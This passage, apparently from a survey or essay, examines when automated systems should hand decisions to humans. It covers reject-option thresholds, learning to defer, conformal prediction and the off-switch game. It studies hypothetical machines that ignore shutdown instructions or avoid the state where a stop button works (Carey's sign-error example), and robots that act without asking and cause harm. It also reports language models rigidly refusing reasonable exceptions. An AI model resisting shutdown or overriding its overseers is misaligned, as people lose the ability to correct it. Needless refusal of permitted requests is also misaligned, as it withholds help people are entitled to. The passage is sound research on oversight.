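| respect privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
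| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites turn a demand into a prohibition. A reply about a spreadsheet does nothing to oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either, so the new wording settles many conversations to which the rule is irrelevant. It also arguably asks for less. Most of the seven people who checked these rewrites found no substantial change in meaning, but other rewrites strayed far from the original meaning. One version of "minimise long-term risks for humanity" required a reply to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, so low entropy is no evidence that a rule still expresses what its authors wanted.

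He and colleagues try to eliminate disagreement, whereas a system that hands over cases needs it as a signal. If an engineer instructs all ten interpreters at the gate to read "vehicle" broadly, they may vote 10–0 on bicycles and the alarm will stop, although the council still hasn't decided the question. The same instruction does settle the case if it comes from the council.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models points to faults in a specification. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote hundreds of thousands of requests that set two values against each other and collected answers from twelve models. Three models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the cases where those five models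 had disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they had disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues interpret a failure by all five as a sign of a fault in the specification, and they found direct contradictions between its principles. The judges were not very reliable, since any two of them agreed on only 68–77% of answers. But most of their disagreements came from different readings of the specification rather than oversights, and a panel is supposed to reveal such differences.

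Disagreement can also be harmless. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm and differed only in how much other safety advice they gave. The judges passed every answer. A designer should therefore ask interpreters whether an act is permitted rather than compare what each would do, since their choices can differ in ways the rules allow.

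*CLAIM* (2026) trains a model to ask the user a clarifying question when different models give diverging answers. The trained model was better than the baselines at detecting when a question was needed.

### Objectives that diverge on new terrain

Some systems follow a numerical objective instead of written rules. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's routes. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test terrain contains only dirt, grass and the target, but after deployment the robot meets lava. The score for lava is arbitrary, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive across it.

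Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, and interprets it in the light of the terrain she had in mind. Let φ(ξ) list how much of each terrain a route ξ crosses, and let w list the weight of each terrain, so that the route scores $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice's true weights are w\*, and the weights she actually wrote are $\tilde w$. The assumption is that she probably wrote weights that lead to good routes on the training map $\tilde M$:

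$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is over the routes a robot would take on the training map if it followed the written weights, and β represents how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the written weights.

The training map has no lava, so Alice's choice provides no evidence about the weight of lava. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 fit what she wrote equally well. A shortcut across two squares of lava loses 20 points if the weight is −10 and gains 20 if it is +10, while a detour over dirt scores the same under all three weights. The robot is therefore confident about dirt and grass but uncertain about lava.

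To act on this uncertainty, the robot finds each route's worst score under any of the plausible weights and takes the route whose worst score is highest, which is the detour. In simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than literal robots, even with only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. For the robots that planned for the worst case, the labels made it harder to infer the true weights and the uncertainty about them, because the labels are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

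Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expected follow-up questions to the designer to solve this. The method also needs a list of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one.

Suppose the council has so far ruled only on cars and walkers at the gate. Its decisions fit "refuse whatever has wheels", "refuse whatever has an engine" and "refuse whatever endangers or disturbs visitors". These objectives disagree about a bicycle, which has wheels but no engine. Only the last objective suggests letting in the army truck, so if the designer leaves it off the list, the gate will refuse the truck without registering any uncertainty.

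### Doubt about the rule and doubt about the facts

A blurred photograph can make a panel disagree as easily as a vague rule can. If the shape under a tarpaulin might be a car or a heap of leaves, an opinion on what "vehicle" means will not help. The program has to separate doubt about what its principal (the person or body it acts for) wants from doubt about the facts and from its own unreliability as a predictor.

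*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) does this by writing several clarified versions of an ambiguous request and collecting the model's answers to each. If $p_k$ is the distribution of answers under reading k, and $\bar p$ is the average over K readings, total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \left[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)\right] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

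The part in brackets is doubt about which reading is right, and the rest is doubt that remains once the reading is fixed. Suppose the readings are "has wheels" and "has an engine". The program is certain to refuse a bicycle under the first and certain to admit it under the second, so total entropy is 1 bit, all of it in the brackets. For the shape under the tarpaulin, the program is undecided under both readings, so total entropy is again 1 bit, but the bracketed part is zero.

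The right response depends on what the system is unsure about. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) has an agent work out where the missing information is, then ask the user about preferences and intentions or use its tools to check facts and policy limits. At the gate, the council's calendar may show whether a memorial delivery is due today, and checking it takes none of the warden's time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) more simply prompts an agent to report its confidence in an action separately from its uncertainty about the request.

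*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes doubt about what the user wants ("specification uncertainty") from doubt about what the language model predicts ("model uncertainty"). Its agent acts by calling software tools, which have fields to fill in. Suppose a user says "call Alex from work" and the contact list has two people called Alex, only one of whom has a work number. The list is enough to identify the right Alex, but a model that uses only the words of the request may still ask which one.

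The agent gives each possible tool call c a probability π(c) of being what the user meant, and treats the options for an empty field as equally likely. It then computes the expected value of perfect information for each question q it might ask, averaging over the possible replies r:

$$\text{EVPI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_c \pi(c \mid q, r)\right] - \max_c \pi(c)$$

A question's value is the expected gain in the probability that the agent's best guess is right. Suppose a flight request leaves open two airports and two days, so that each of four bookings has a probability of 25%. Asking for the day raises the probability of the best guess to 50%, so the question has a value of 0.25. Asking for both the day and the airport raises it to 100%, for a value of 0.75. Even a natural-sounding question has no value if its answer would not favour any of the four bookings. The agent subtracts a penalty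 for asking about the same field again, and acts when no remaining question has a high enough value.

Suri and colleagues report that their agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 59.7% of its tool calls right in every detail on ambiguous requests, asking an average of 1.39 questions per task. The strongest rival method got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. Suri and colleagues' agent also asked roughly one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

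Their claim that the method cleanly separates the two kinds of uncertainty seems too strong. A language model proposes the candidate calls, so an intention that matches none of them gets no probability, much like an objective missing from the robot's list. The formula also treats all wrong calls as equally bad.

Some questions about what a principal wants may have no answer yet. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also uses the term "specification uncertainty", and assumes that people could write down their preferences if they had enough time. Hart's toy car makes this assumption doubtful, because the council has never considered such a case and may have no preference to report. If it has none, asking it about toy cars means asking it to make a new decision, which is escalation even if it looks like a request for information.

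### False alarms and false agreement

Interpreters make mistakes, so a panel will sometimes split over a settled case. Suppose each of ten interpreters independently gets 2% of settled cases wrong. At least one will dissent in 18% of those cases, but two or more will dissent in only 1.6%. Ignoring a lone dissenter removes most false alarms, but it also misses more real disputes. For example, if a tenth of all reasonable interpreters would dissent, a random panel of ten contains at most one of them 74% of the time. Running each interpreter several times also helps, because a verdict that changes from run to run is probably noise.

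These figures assume that interpreters err independently, but language models don't. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of N forecasters, they are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that copies of the same model tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead every forecaster, but shared training data probably also contributes.

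*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for panels, although it presents the finding as bad news. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. Disagreement within a panel can therefore be a useful signal to escalate even when the majority vote is a poor way to choose the answer, though escalating at any dissent among 15 models would mean escalating very often.

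Varying only the interpretive strategy can miss disagreement that appears between models. He and colleagues' five models disagreed about the equality rule in 94% of conversations, but when a single model read the rule under different strategies, its readings hardly varied, with an entropy of only 0.029. Three or four strategies captured most of the disagreement that all twelve produced in that model. A designer with a limited budget should therefore probably combine a few strategies with several different models.

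Even a varied panel may agree when a clear rule gives an absurd result. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 language models and 303 people ten situations in which a policy often conflicted with common sense. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92% would buy it, but the models almost always refused. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. About 73% of people would take it back, a split with an entropy of 0.85, but most models again refused, so a panel of them would have classed both cases as settled.

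The experiment somewhat overstates how rigid the models are, because it allowed only yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o declined to buy the flour but proposed telling the friend about the price, which is close to leaving the decision to a human.

Telling the models to reason within an ethical framework barely changed their decisions. Training on human judgments worked better. The average gap between GPT-4o's refusal rates and people's fell from 43 percentage points to 16 after training on 50 human answers with explanations, and to 29 with yes-or-no answers alone. Some of the improvement carried over to situations not in the training data. A panel could include a model trained this way as the member most likely to reject an absurd result.

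A program can also check a unanimous verdict against the purpose of the rule. Ten literal readers will all vote to refuse the army truck. The program could then ask each of them what the ban on vehicles is for and whether this refusal serves that purpose. Keeping out a family car protects quiet and safety, but keeping out a truck that will stand on a plinth protects neither, so the check flags only the truck. This procedure applies Fuller's argument and has the same weakness, because people can disagree about a rule's purpose as well as its words. The program should still keep the barrier down while it escalates the case, because it has no authority to waive the rule.

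## When is a case worth a person's time?

A program that detects a doubtful case still has to determine whether to call someone. If the gate's program estimates a 90% chance that it should refuse a cargo bike, interrupting the warden may be worse than an occasional wrong guess. Over-escalation means handing over cases that the system could have decided acceptably, when the errors avoided don't justify the reviewer's time. A missed escalation is a case that the system decided alone but should have handed over. To balance the two, a designer has to weigh a reviewer's time against the harm from a wrong decision.

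### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the program's preferred action is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action and $c_l$ the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer never errs. Acting alone then costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, while a review costs $c_l$ whatever the answer turns out to be. The program should act when

$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_l, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge 1-\frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

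If the council would accept up to four reviews to prevent one mistake, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it would accept up to twenty, the threshold is 95%. A program that is 80% sure should therefore act in the first case and call the warden in the second. The council only has to choose this ratio, so it doesn't need to put a money value on a mistake or a review.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best strategy for a classifier that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Chow had written about the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957, according to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025).

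When there are only two possible answers, the rule divides the probability scale into three zones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error, the classifier should never abstain and ask a person, because the more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

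Some mistakes at the gate are probably worse than others. Suppose wrongly admitting an arrival is as bad as using 20 reviews, and wrongly refusing one is as bad as using 4. If r is the probability that the right answer is "refuse", the expected loss, measured in reviews, is 20r for admitting, 4(1 − r) for refusing, and 1 for calling the warden. The gate should admit when r is at most 5%, refuse when r is at least 75%, and call the warden in between. Franc and colleagues give the general rule, which is to abstain when every possible answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

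All this depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a program is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a 95% threshold lets it act on cases where the expected loss from error equals four reviews instead of one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A gate that is overconfident about bicycles but not about cars could use a higher threshold for bicycles.

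### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer errs with probability q, handing over a case costs $c_l + q\,c_w$ on average, and the threshold falls:

$$p \ge 1-q-\frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

If the warden is wrong 10% of the time (q = 10%) and a mistake is as bad as the time spent on four reviews, the program should act without asking once it is 65% sure. A program that is 70% sure should therefore act on its own, although it should ask if the warden never made mistakes.

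The value of q should be the reviewer's error rate on similar cases. A warden who is wrong 10% of the time overall might misjudge 30% of the shapes that arrive after dark. At that rate the threshold is 45%, so when the choice is between admitting and refusing, the program should never call the warden about these arrivals, however unsure it is.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, make the same point with a medical example. A model that detects melanoma is inaccurate and has low confidence on the kind without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", which trains a model to take the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. They also proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every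 abstention, is the special case in which the reviewer does equally well on every example. In their experiments, deferring made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the reviewer was biased or inconsistent. They used simulated reviewers because data on real decisions were hard to get.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical way to train such a system. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers. If $s_y(x)$ is the share of probability that the network gives to the correct answer y, $s_\perp(x)$ is the share it gives to "defer", and m is the expert's answer, the training loss is

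$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x)$$

The left term rewards the network for the correct answer. The right term rewards it for deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. Suppose that on some input the classifier's best answer is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, to its best answer and 0.9/1.9, or 47%, to "defer", so it defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule when reviews are free, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

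A designer could instead train the classifier first and compare its confidence with the expert's afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier can only separate two classes with a straight line. In their example, the data contain a large group that the expert always gets right and a smaller group that a straight line could separate. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and fits neither. When the two parts are trained together, the classifier can leave the large group to the expert and fit only the small one. At the gate, the program would not need to be excellent at judging lorries if the wardens already were.

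The method needs a record of how the expert answered questions whose right answers are known. A novel case usually has no such record, so q has to be a guess.

### Several reviewers

Recent work extends the rule to a choice among several experts, who may be people or larger and more expensive models. Each case goes to the expert with the lowest total of fee and expected loss from mistakes. Training a model to make this choice is the difficult part. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that earlier training methods for several experts could miss a perfect assignment of cases even when the model was capable of learning one. They give loss functions that avoid this under mild conditions.

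Training can also take a lot of experts' time, since the standard method collects every expert's answer to every example. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consult at most one expert per example and favour examples on which the remaining candidate routing rules disagree. They report matching the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries.

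*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both who should decide a case and what information to send with it. Here is how that might work for the army truck, if a mistake carries a penalty of 20 and looking up the council's calendar carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Who decides, and with what | Chance of error | Expected cost of errors | Fees | Total |
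|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden alone | 20% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Warden with calendar | 5% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Council clerk alone | 10% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Council clerk with calendar | 9% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The clerk is the better choice without the calendar, but the warden is better with it, because the clerk already knew most of what the calendar shows. Montreuil and colleagues prove that an obvious way of training a system to choose both an expert and a source of information can go wrong. In their example, one expert has a loss of 0.10 unaided and 0.90 with an expensive source, while another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The system should pick the first expert and skip the source. But the combined training loss counts the expensive source against that expert, even though nobody would use it, so the system picks the second.

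### Choosing an error rate instead of a price

Designers often can't quantify the harm of a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, mention how hard it is to quantify how bad it is for an autopilot to hand control back to a driver. Their alternative is selective prediction, which judges a system that can abstain by its error rate on the cases it answers. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers both the error rate and coverage, and a plot of one against the other shows the designer which combinations are available.

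Geifman and El-Yaniv let the designer name a target error rate and then look for a threshold that meets it. The algorithm sorts a set of labelled cases by the classifier's confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the mistakes among the cases above it. If there are k mistakes in m answered cases, it solves this equation for b:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The solution b is the true error rate at which the probability of k or fewer mistakes is δ. For example, if the gate makes no mistakes in 300 answered cases and δ is 5%, then $(1-b)^{300} = 0.05$ and b is about 1%. The designer can say with 95% confidence that the gate's error rate on answered cases is below 1%. The algorithm raises the threshold if b is above the target and lowers it if b is below. Because it tries several thresholds, it divides δ by the number of tries.

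They tested the method on a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, with δ at 0.1%. The first three columns of the table give their results on about 5,000 test pictures. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate on the extra pictures the network answers when the target is relaxed by one step.

| Target error | Coverage | Error on answered pictures | Error on the extra pictures |
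|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

The last column is the one to compare with Chow's threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) reports Chow's finding that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. At the best stopping point, then, the next case to answer has a $c_l/c_w$ chance of being wrong. If a mistake is as bad as four reviews, the designer should stop when that chance reaches 25%, which in this table is close to the 3% target. If a mistake is as bad as twenty reviews, even the 2% target is too loose, because the extra pictures are wrong 9% of the time, above the 5% limit.

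A target error rate can sound much stricter than it is. A council that allows 5% errors across all the cases its gate decides may be letting the gate decide some cases where it is wrong 40% of the time, as if a mistake were only two and a half times as bad as a review. Franc and colleagues proved that setting a cost, a target error rate or a target coverage always leads to the same kind of strategy, which answers when the expected loss is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. A designer who sets only a target error rate or coverage is therefore still implying how much worse a mistake is than a review, and it is worth working out that ratio.

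### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers with a guaranteed limit, α, on how often the set misses the right one. The designer takes n calibration cases whose right answers are known and scores each as 1 minus the probability the program gave the right answer, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.2. The designer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new case, the program lists every answer that, scored the same way, does not exceed that value.

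With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the program lists every answer it gives a probability of at least 30%. When it gives "refuse" 80% and "admit" 20%, the list contains only "refuse", and the gate acts. When the split is 60 to 40, the list contains both answers, and the gate calls the warden.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right answer is on the list. This guarantee doesn't require the program's probabilities to be accurate. A poorly calibrated program will produce longer lists and call the warden more often, but its lists will still contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

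That promise covers all cases together, not just the ones the program decides alone. Out of 1,000 arrivals, up to about 100 may get a list that lacks the right answer. The gate has only two possible answers, so a list with both always includes the right one, and every miss falls on an arrival that the gate decides alone. If it decides 600 alone, up to about 100 of those could be wrong, an error rate of about 17%.

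### Where the guarantees stop

Both methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled cases used for calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound requires the calibration and future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal prediction requires slightly less: every ordering of the calibration and future cases must be equally likely. Neither condition holds when a new kind of case starts to arrive.

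Suppose the gate decides 10,000 arrivals a year by itself, with a valid guarantee of at most 1% errors. Then a riding school opens next to the park, and 500 of the next 10,000 arrivals are riders whom the program confidently misjudges. If it still makes 1% errors on the rest, its overall error rate is nearly 6%. The guarantee no longer applies to this park because it holds only while new arrivals resemble the ones it was based on.

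A guarantee can also hold while the system fails on every novel case. If ten of the 10,000 arrivals are novel and the gate gets all ten wrong, it can make another 90 mistakes and stay within 1%. This is arguably the more serious limitation for someone worried about novel cases, because an average over all cases contains very little information about the rare ones, and no amount of fresh calibration data changes that.

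Calibration cases also need right answers, which unsettled cases may not have. If the labels for bicycles come from one employee, the measured error rate shows only how often the gate disagrees with that employee. The p in Chow's formula also requires a right answer, so for an unsettled case it probably makes most sense to read p as the chance that the person with authority would approve the action.

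### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure what a person wants. The robot can immediately take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

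If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so the result is worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, and the same must be true of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Suppose U is +10 with a probability of 70% and −20 with a probability of 30%. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Asking yields 7, because the person approves the good action and stops the bad one. Asking therefore adds 6 on average, so the robot should ask if the burden of asking is less than 6. Chow's formula also gives 6, since $(1-p)c_w$ is 0.3 × 20.

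Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked why a machine would leave its own off switch working. For a robot, disabling the switch is equivalent to acting at once. It does better to leave the switch alone if it thinks that U, the value of its action, could be positive or negative and that the person knows which. If the robot instead regards the person as a random hazard, like lightning, that stops it 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.7 times as much as acting at once, so it does better to act.

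Asking is less valuable when the person can make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e regardless of U, asking yields 7 − 13e. At an error rate of 10%, that is still 5.7, and asking is better than acting until e reaches about 46%. Asking is harder to justify if the robot assigns a 95% probability to U being +10. Acting now then yields 8.5 and asking yields 9.5 − 10.5e, so asking is better only if the person is wrong less than about 10% of the time, even if the question takes none of the person's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

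Their own model of error is more favorable to the judge, because they assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. That assumption seems reasonable for a choice between two routes to school, but less so for large harms that are hard to see.

In simulations, making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified, so that it always deferred, made it less useful. The loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a robot so unsure of what the person wants that it waits for approval too often to be of much use.

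### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The code works on only one version of the user's operating system, either 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

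| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should say no, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should say yes, because it is worth +2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking, and asks only about code for version 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So always asking isn't the best policy, even when the user is perfectly rational and asking has no downside.

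The result depends on the assistant's question containing no information. If the assistant could say which version the code was for, the user would approve the two good combinations and reject the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can safely make all the decisions. More limited communication doesn't always help, and can even make the assistant defer less. This suggests that designers should include what the system has observed in an escalation.

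*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. In one example, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the fast grasp it has planned will topple the stack. The grasp is worth −840 if there is a hazard and +430 if there isn't. The human operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. From the operator's view, the grasp has an expected value of +49, so the operator would approve it. The robot expects this approval, and asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the outcome, so it goes ahead and the stack falls.

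If the robot and the operator had agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would have known from the question to stop the grasp. Under that agreement, asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 12% chance (100/840, the ratio of $c_l$ to $c_w$ in Chow's rule) that the operator has the preferences that make the grasp so harmful. The agreement works only if the robot doesn't ask about everything, which is a reason to avoid over-escalation besides saving the reviewer's time.

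### Carey's objection

The off-switch argument depends on the machine having the right kind of uncertainty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which the programmer may have made a mistake. A risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the machine's formula contains a sign error, which would make it compute +54 instead of −50.

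A machine with the error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it calculates that the action is worth more than 1 either way. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. The error and the −50 outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Everything else that can happen adds less than 2 to the average, so the person would be better off without the machine. The machine is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theory recommends, but none of the possibilities it considers is the true one. The robot that learned from Alice's reward function has the same weakness if the true objective is missing from its list.

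One proposed safeguard has the machine follow the person's instructions for a while and check how well it predicts them before it acts alone. Carey describes a machine for which this check fails. It can't tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as a single action, so its predictions of the person look perfect even though it always performs the worse one.

If engineers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, the game's value is positive again, at 0.9. This no longer holds if the machine can find a path that avoids the state in which the button works. Carey concludes that a machine needs a small, simple override that engineers can verify separately and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

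The objection also applies to cost thresholds, because the same program usually estimates p and decides whether to ask. If someone mistakenly sets the cost of wrongly refusing an ambulance to zero, the gate will never call the warden about an ambulance. A separate circuit that calls the warden whenever a microphone picks up a siren would work despite that mistake.

### What a price leaves out

The loss from a mistake depends on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose two mistakes would each cause a loss of 20 if left uncorrected, but the warden can correct one of them on the evening round, which reduces its total loss to 2. If a review counts as a loss of 1, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 50% for the reversible action and 95% for the other. If a designer assigns the same loss to every mistake, the system will ask for review too often before actions that are easy to reverse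 and too rarely before the others.

The threshold is hard to use when the harm would be severe and permanent. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the program should act only when it is at least 99.9% sure. To confirm an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the designer would need about 3,000 similar cases with no mistakes, and novel cases don't have that many precedents. There may also be no chance to learn from the first mistake. It is probably safer to list some actions that always need approval, however confident the program is. But such a list sends easy cases to the reviewer along with the hard ones, and it can be unclear which actions a general word like "irreversible" covers.

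The formula also adds together losses to different people. When the gate wrongly turns away a disabled visitor, the visitor bears the loss, while the council saves a minute of the warden's time. The total loss may be lower when the gate acts alone, even though the visitor would reasonably object. Madras and colleagues address part of this problem by penalising differences in error rates between groups. The formula also treats the loss from each review as fixed, although it grows when many cases need the same reviewer.

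Authority is harder to quantify. Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the machine should decide whenever it is more likely than the reviewer to be right. That makes sense if the reviewer is there for accuracy. But if the council has the authority to decide whether horses may enter the park, then on Hart's view there is no right answer until the council decides. The council's error rate q is then zero by definition, and p is the machine's chance of correctly predicting that decision. Chow's rule would still let a machine that predicts the council correctly 99% of the time act without consulting it, as long as a mistake is less than 100 times as bad as a review.

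As with the sergeant's patrol, being able to predict a choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it. So the council can name the questions it reserves for itself or the warden, and apply the cost threshold only to the others.

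## Can asking for help guarantee safety in unfamiliar situations?

Cost thresholds and conformal guarantees allow a steady rate of mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake could do irreparable harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a system that can ask a person for help can avoid such harm on unfamiliar inputs nearly as well as that person would.

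They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including a car crash or a serious medical error. An agent receives a sequence of T inputs. For each input $x_t$, it either chooses an action itself or queries a mentor, which is their name for the reviewer, and takes the action the mentor would take. A query is therefore an escalation. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

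$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Two steps with payoffs of 99% and 90%, for example, give an 89.1% chance. People see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so the agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

If $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the mentor would take on input x, the agent's regret is

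$$R_T=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 98% chance, the regret is about 0.01. The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

### Why trial and error fails

Most algorithms that learn while they act try every kind of action and keep what works. They usually guarantee that the average regret per step approaches zero over time. Suppose such an algorithm makes $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in T steps, and each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. In 10,000 steps it makes mistakes on only 100, or 1%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. In a million steps the mistake rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero.

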